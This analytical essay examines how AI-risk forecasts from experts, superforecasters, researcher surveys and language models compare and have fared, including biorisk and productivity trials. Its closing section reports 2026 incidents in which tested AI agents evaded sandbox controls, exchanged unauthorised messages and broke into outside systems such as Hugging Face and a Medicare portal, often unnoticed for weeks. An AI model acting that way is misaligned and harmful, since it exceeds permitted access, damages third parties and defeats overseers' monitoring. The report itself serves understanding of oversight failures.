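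This is convergence about the size of AI's impact, not about its risk. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases and a person who expects it to kill most people could both put 100% on level 10. Superforecasters expected slightly less impact than experts did, but in the 2026 survey more of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (70%, compared with 58% of experts).

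### Catastrophes and smaller disasters

FRI asked the panel directly about risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The slow and rapid columns below come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the middle column comes from another FRI report, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

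| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts commit the experts in advance to changing their estimates by specific amounts. If progress is rapid, the median estimate for 2100 should roughly double, from 5% to 10%, and if progress is slow, it should fall to about 2%. In 2030 FRI can check whether the experts move that far. Tetlock's political experts made similar commitments but changed their estimates by less than they had committed to.

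In 2022 the AI experts put the odds of a catastrophe about six times as high as the superforecasters did. FRI's summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether that gap has closed.

It does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

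The two groups clearly agree about this event, but this is weak evidence that they agree about catastrophe. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50. Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Someone can be almost sure that an AI error will one day black out a city and still think that AI will never kill 800 million people.

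The panel's next wave was about the benefits of AI. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of longer lives and fewer deaths from disease. FRI doesn't seem to have published a later wave on risk, so its latest risk figures predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

### Learning, recruitment and different questions

Superforecasters seem to have learned something about the speed of AI. In August 2025, METR published results from a survey with FRI about whether AI would speed up its own development (METR, 2025). Experts gave a median chance of 20% to a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the effective computing power behind AI, and superforecasters gave 8%. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected some milestones earlier than the experts did. They thought a model would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks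 by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the reversal is only suggestive.

Recruitment could explain much of the rest. The median AI expert in 2022 gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median LEAP expert gave 5% for nearly the same event and period. The 2022 tournament may have attracted many experts who were already worried about extinction, and LEAP's economists and policy specialists may include fewer such people. This is more likely than that experts grew that much less worried during four years in which AI beat their forecasts.

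Even if the superforecasters had stayed at their 2022 median of 2.1%, replacing the 2022 experts with the LEAP experts would have cut the ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds from about 6 to about 2.5. A drop in the ratio is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the groups persuaded each other.

Agreement also depends on the question, as the opponents in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came much closer when FRI counted more kinds of harm over a longer period. To separate learning from these other explanations, FRI could ask the LEAP panel the tournament's questions about catastrophe and extinction, and ask them again of everyone from 2022 who is willing to answer.

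### A forecast of what other panellists will say

FRI asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%. When FRI launched the panel, it reported this as the average expert giving a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out the mistake, and FRI then corrected the wording in its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

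The difference can be large. If p is an expert's probability that progress will really be rapid, the share she should predict is

predicted share = p × share who say "rapid" if it is + (1 − p) × share who say "rapid" if it isn't

If she thinks 80% of panellists would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where there was none, her answer of 23% implies that p is about 19%. If she instead expects 60% and 20%, the same answer implies that p is 7.5%. FRI could not have worked out p without asking her how well she expected her colleagues to judge.

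The answer to FRI's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on the panel's opinion. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. An expert could reasonably raise her forecast because she expected FRI to recruit panellists who were more enthusiastic, without changing her own mind about AI.

### What the panel got wrong early

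The panel's checkable forecasts have so far tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast AI's best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

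According to a note under that report, this result exaggerates the progress. The test set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Counting the problems that any model could solve, the improvement was from three to five rather than from one to five. The objection is fair, but the panel was forecasting the best single score, and the median expert's forecast for that was about five years too late.

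A forecast from spring 2026 may turn out to be wrong in a similar way. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median expert expected the longest such task to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

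Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as an anomaly for forecasters because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. One failure it lists is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

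Some forecasting specialists consulted by Astral Codex Ten doubt that there is a special problem, because advances in AI are correlated and many wrong forecasts may amount to a single mistake. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical rates and adjusts them slightly, works badly for AI. On either view, the forecasters share an error, so asking more forecasters would not remove it.

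The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. Underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating danger, but if these experts have been expecting progress to be too slow, they should by their own reasoning raise their estimates of the risk.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers. In its two latest rounds, from late 2023 and December 2024, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5% to 10%. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reported the second result when AI Impacts published it in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

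A small shift in answers could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two in every hundred move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the result was close to the 50% threshold. The average, which is less sensitive to such jumps, rose from about 16% to 18%.

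The wording of the question mattered as much as the year. In 2023 some respondents were asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median estimate was already 10%. Small changes in wording can affect forecasts of AI progress even more. In 2024 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the even-chance date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

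AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey invitation to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. When so few of those invited reply, a small difference in who answers can change the result. Suppose 20,000 researchers are invited, and 8,000 of them put the risk at 10% or more. If one in eight of these worried researchers replies, and one in 12 of the others, each group will send 1,000 replies. Half of the respondents will be worried, compared with 40% of the researchers invited.

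Nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that one sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he disliked its framing. AI Impacts also thinks it probably reached too few researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds participants.

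These surveys also don't follow the same people over time, so they can't show whether anyone was persuaded. They don't show much agreement within a single year either. In 2024, 34% of researchers said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the current pace.

### Surveys that measure different things

A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then answer again, produces convergence more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 international experts. MIT Sloan lists Peter Slattery of MIT and Alexander Saeri and Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland among its authors. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts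 Warn*. They put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% if business continued as usual. Many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a famous colleague. But the experts saw no new outcomes between rounds, so any convergence among them came from reading each other's reasons.

The Delphi and LEAP panels may agree quite closely about the next five years while using the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. The LEAP experts gave only a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which seems to contradict the Delphi panel's warning. But the Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, among other criteria. LEAP used the same financial threshold in its question about smaller disasters, for which its experts'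 forecasts imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

Two surveys reached the news in November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes what is probably the same survey, an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. In that poll, 39.2% wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, 54.9% in total.

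If so, the poll is new, but the difference between its result and the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024 is weak evidence that opinion shifted sharply, because Cybernews asked what developers should do, while AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic. Even with a perfectly random sample, a poll of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About 30% of the Cybernews respondents also called it "very plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but "very plausible" can't be converted into a probability.

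In the other survey, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number. Surveys that report only a median leave this third group out, which makes informed opinion look more definite than it is.

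The table shows how little the surveys have in common. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Survey | Sample | Recruitment | Response rate | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Authors at leading AI venues | 15% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 10% | The same | None given | Median 10% |
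| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 | International experts | – | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other criteria | About 2030 | Over 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | 339 experts at launch | Prominent people in four fields | – | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | Median 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | The same panel | The same | – | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 | Authors of AI papers | – | Major risk to humanity from self-improving AI | Five years | 30% "very plausible" |
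| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | 50 | Nordic researchers and experts | – | Extinction or comparable loss of control | 2050 | Split, up to 80% |

Only the two AI Impacts rows can be even roughly compared over time, because the question and the kind of respondent stayed the same. The 10% in the second row and LEAP's 5% by 2100 measure different outcomes, so they don't show that machine-learning researchers are more worried than LEAP's experts. Someone who expects AI to take control of the world without killing many people would count towards the 10% but not the 5%.

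Recruitment can distort a survey even when the question is clear. For example, researchers surveyed people at a Harvard book event in 2026, but anyone who attends such an event is already interested in its subject. As with selection into jobs, this could keep the average opinion in the room high or low almost regardless of the true risk.

### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects risk forecasts from language models instead of people. FRI uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, with at most one from each model family. It asks each model for the probability of various disasters and publishes the median. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

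| AI catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the four forecasts were therefore more than twice the experts' median.

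Language models have no salaries, grants or shares to protect, and they didn't choose their work because of what they believed. If only selection and incentives distorted human estimates, a model's forecast would be a very useful check on those estimates.

But models learn from text that people wrote, and people who fear extinction from AI are probably more likely to write about it than people who find the idea silly. Companies then train their models further, including in how to discuss sensitive subjects, and all four of AIRO's models come from two companies with strong public positions on AI risk. Their training data may also include the surveys that their forecasts are supposed to check. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. That could be a coincidence, but the four models' forecasts still shouldn't be treated as independent.

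FRI bases its case for trusting the models on their recent accuracy. In July 2026 it announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. In a contest reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best forecasting bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been luck.

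These contests used questions that resolved soon afterwards, so they don't show whether AI models can make accurate long-range forecasts, a doubt that also applies to superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten also reports that, about a year before AIRO's launch, FRI found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Some of AIRO's questions are conditional. The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 when they assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than they had predicted, but nobody yet knows how far to trust that number.

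Models allow experiments that would be impossible with people. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test of long-range forecasting, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to predict them. To test for borrowed opinions, researchers could similarly train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the literature on AI risk, then give both the same technical evidence and ask for a forecast. If both forecasts were 6%, the estimate would probably not just repeat what worried people had written. If the second model's forecast were 0.1%, the researchers would still have to work out whether leaving out the literature had removed a bias or some good arguments.

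## Safety researchers' forecasts of results they could check

Safety researchers who forecast test scores or the results of laboratory trials can learn within months or a few years whether they were right. In four cases between 2021 and 2026, safety researchers and specialists in related fields recorded forecasts before anyone knew the results. They underestimated what AI could do and overestimated how much it would help the people using it.

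### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about how AI will develop. Yudkowsky has warned for years that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, while Christiano, a safety researcher, thinks the risk is considerably lower. In November 2021 they found a question that would be settled fairly soon, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which he later took to mean exactly 16%.

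AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. He had thought this outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, and the likelihood ratio between their views is

16% ÷ 8% = 2

If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally on questions of this kind could now reasonably give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Neither forecast was good. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky would have to win five independent bets at these odds before the evidence in his favour passed 20 to 1.

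Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to far beyond human ones, from 30% to 50%. To turn these numbers into an estimate of catastrophe, he would also have to say how likely catastrophe is with and without a hard takeoff. Suppose he thought catastrophe had a 50% chance after a hard takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise. The medal would then raise his estimate from 22% to 30%. If he thought the chance was 20% either way, the medal would not change his estimate. The bet does not help to decide between these two views, and if Yudkowsky's estimate were 95%, the two men would still be at least 65 points apart.

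Yudkowsky's win concerned a mathematics contest for school students, and an onlooker could easily make too much of it by counting it towards everything he believes. Averaging Yudkowsky's 95% and Christiano's 20% gives 57.5%, and doubling Yudkowsky's weight would raise that to 70%. Christiano originally suggested doubling the weight, but later agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question. One commenter preferred a factor of 1.05, which would raise the average to 58.4%.

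Christiano also explained that the bet tested so little because he had never worked on automated theorem proving, he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for it, and there was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. They had looked for a more revealing question but found none. Christiano was willing to bet on a greater than 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and under the terms Christiano proposed, Yudkowsky would be paid only once the end looked close.

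According to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed the result in 2025. Neither man seems to have published a revised estimate of the risk of catastrophe in response.

### A virology test passed years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also asked when AI would reach certain scores on biology tests, and how the risk would change if it did. One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

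The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. These forecasts were therefore at least five years too late. The tournament's participants and the LEAP panel also underestimated how fast AI would progress.

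This miss matters more than most because the experts had also estimated how much the result would raise the risk of harm. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team by early 2026. Someone who held both views must have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the team by then, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already comes to 0.3%. AI did match the team, so by that person's own reasoning, their estimate of the risk should have risen fivefold.

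### Two trials in which AI helped less than expected

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment on whether AI makes skilled programmers faster. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Beforehand, 34 economists forecast that AI would reduce the time per task by 39%, 54 machine-learning experts forecast 38%, and the programmers forecast 24%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI.

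The programmers still thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, but using the tools for dozens of hours had not taught them whether the tools helped. To find out, they would have needed to compare their times with and without AI, as METR did.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported early results from a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, because many programmers now refuse to do half their work without AI, especially as the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Because of this self-selection, METR considers its data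 very weak evidence about how much the tools have improved. The 2025 forecasts were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but they might be more accurate for later ones.

The other trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025 with their safety filters off. The trial mainly measured how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

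*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before being told the results. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
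|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of 27% implied that about 21 of the 77 people with language models would succeed. Only four did, which is far too few for chance to explain. The forecasts of how much the models would help are harder to judge, because only nine people in the whole trial completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that this left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

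Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. That is right for the success rates, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they may have best predicted the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that language models made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the three core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists' median forecasts also imply a ratio of 1.3.

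### Ability underestimated, usefulness overestimated

In both cases about ability, AI reached a milestone that the forecasters had thought unlikely or years away, but in both trials, access to AI did less for people than the forecasters expected. Forecasters can make both kinds of error because passing a test is different from helping someone in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as the laboratory trial, reports that people with limited training who used language models performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. Optimists can cite the laboratory trial and pessimists the computer tasks, and both are sound evidence about mid-2020s AI.

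Two opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will pass a virology test this year and a 40% chance that, if it does, it could guide a novice through making a virus. She would put the chance of both at 4%. If the correct figures were 80% and 5%, the chance of both would also be 4%, so her estimate would be right even though both figures behind it were wrong.

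Suppose she learns that AI has passed the test. She corrects her first number to 100%, keeps the second, and raises her overall estimate to 40%. The correct estimate is now 5%. Accurate feedback on one link has made her overall estimate much worse, because her error on that link had been offsetting her error on the other. Someone who learned only about a disappointing laboratory trial could end up with an estimate that is too low.

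Four cases are too few to establish that AI experts in general make this pair of errors. Hong and colleagues cite research in which forecasters also overestimated the effects of social programmes, so the second error may have little to do with AI. Surprising results attract more attention than expected ones, so a list of well-known forecasts will contain too many failures. Most of the forecasters in these four cases were economists, biologists, machine-learning researchers or superforecasters rather than full-time AI safety researchers.

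### Who changed a risk estimate after a miss

The laboratory trial is the clearest case of forecasters learning they had been wrong and then publicly restating their estimates of a serious harm. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

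The forecasters' response to the evidence was sensible. The trial had shown that novices did worse at laboratory work than most forecasters expected, with or without AI, but the outbreak could also come from skilled people or an accident. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial lowered their median estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%, and the others lowered theirs too. The two groups' starting estimates had differed only slightly. Similarly, short-run accuracy was unrelated to long-run views in the 2022 tournament.

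The forecasters also converged. When they considered what a future trial might show, the middle half of their risk estimates covered a much narrower range than before. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and people who see that their number is unusual often move towards the middle. Parry and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They could have done so by showing half the forecasters only the results and the other half only one another's forecasts.

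The virology test produced no such revision. Williams and colleagues' median expert had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. At least four months after o3 matched that team, the forecasters in the laboratory study put the risk of a slightly broader event at 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' estimate *without* the condition. The two groups were composed differently and consisted mostly of different people, so individual experts may not have contradicted their own forecasts. Some forecasters may not have heard about o3's result, or may have decided that the test meant less once a model had passed it. Still, as a prediction of what experts would believe after AI passed the test, 1.5% was five times too high.

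The programmers' trial did not lead to a revised risk estimate either, because nobody had asked the forecasters what the result would imply about any danger.

### From a test result to the risk of catastrophe

A test is evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that what it measures makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a trial measures whether novices can make a dangerous virus with AI's help. Call this ability M, a positive trial result R, and an AI-assisted epidemic in the next few years U. If the trial tells us about the epidemic only by telling us about M, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is

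[P(R | M) × P(M | U) + P(R | not M) × P(not M | U)] ÷ [P(R | M) × P(M | not U) + P(R | not M) × P(not M | not U)]

Suppose the trial comes out positive 90% of the time if novices have the ability and 10% of the time if they don't. An optimist and a pessimist accept these figures but disagree about what holds attackers back. The optimist thinks hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, and the pessimist thinks those who want to start one lack the skill.

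| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk before the trial | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that novices have the ability, if an epidemic is coming | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that they have it, if no epidemic is coming | 50% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| Estimate after a positive result | 1.2% | 38% |
| Estimate after a negative result | 0.8% | 6% |

For both people, a positive result multiplies the odds that novices have the ability by nine, but it multiplies the optimist's odds of an epidemic by only 1.16. A larger or longer trial would hardly help, because even a perfect one could multiply those odds by at most 60% ÷ 50%, or 1.2. For the pessimist, the limit is 90% ÷ 30%, or 3. These limits depend on the last link, between the ability and the harm, which the trial does not measure.

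People who build formal models of AI risk run into the same problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a direct formula for converting test scores into risk as infeasible, because the links between them are too complex. Experts estimate the links instead by looking at the hardest tasks a model can solve, inferring what else it could probably do, and judging how much that would help an attacker at each stage of an attack. Their estimates may be good, but they rely on the same kind of judgement that needed checking.

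How well experts can check their forecasts depends on the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, with sophisticated modern biological attacks, which have a base rate of practically zero. Biosecurity experts therefore have to imagine attacks that nobody has carried out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Some participants wanted to try language models as simulated experts, and the workshop discussed promising results in which the models' estimates closely tracked those of human experts. But this agreement would be reassuring only if the human experts were right.

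A test is a sounder basis for a risk estimate if it measures something the harm cannot happen without. If novices can start an epidemic only by completing certain laboratory tasks, and they keep failing at those tasks even with the best AI, then the risk from novices is low whatever people believe about their motives. Hong and colleagues' trial partly meets this standard, but they warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than the real thing. However, they tested models from 2025 on users who mostly had trouble getting accurate answers from them, and newer models or more practised users might do better.

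Including the safeguards would also help. Williams and colleagues' median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Testing the model alone can't show which of these two situations applies.

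Forecasters should also write down in advance how each result would change their estimates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have made similar commitments. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without, their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They don't expect such a result soon, and forecast that 7% of people would succeed with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since the forecasters could be overcorrecting for having overestimated AI's help once before.

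Finally, developers can check how well tests predict failures that happen often. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would fail in various ways in real use. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised ones on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the relevant data. The first forecasts showed no statistically clear advantage in either of the two comparisons the researchers had registered for judging the method, and the revised ones showed an advantage in one.

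This is real outcome feedback, and it also exposed clerical mistakes. For an earlier model, the researchers had registered a rate of 74 cases of invented facts per 100,000 replies, when the correct rate was 267.7. Developers could use such feedback to learn how far to trust their tests for common failures. They would still have to guess whether the same tests work for a failure that a model might commit once, deliberately, when it had evidence that nobody was checking.

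## Evaluators and laboratory safety staff in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or training got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, and often nobody noticed for weeks. These incidents gave people who write risk assessments for AI companies feedback they seldom get. None was a catastrophe, so the incidents could not show whose estimate of catastrophic risk was right. But the assessments also relied on more modest assumptions, such as that test environments were sealed and that staff would notice an agent breaking out of one, and some of these turned out to be false.

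### How long the incidents took to notice

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then discovered that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests.

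The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
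|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 24 September |

The Hugging Face break-in became known fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the break-in the next day.

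The other victims had noticed much less. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without its email. The breach was public by 24 September, about 14 weeks after it happened, when Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

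In both cases the developer found out by searching its old records, which it did because of Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and had identified all three incidents by the following day. Its files had contained evidence of the earliest ones since April.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six. A casual check would probably have missed them. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for a 50% chance.

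Even when staff saw warning signs, they did not always stop testing. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team removed some of their access and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the messages. Nobody had yet noticed any harm outside the company, and near misses can reassure people as well as alarm them.

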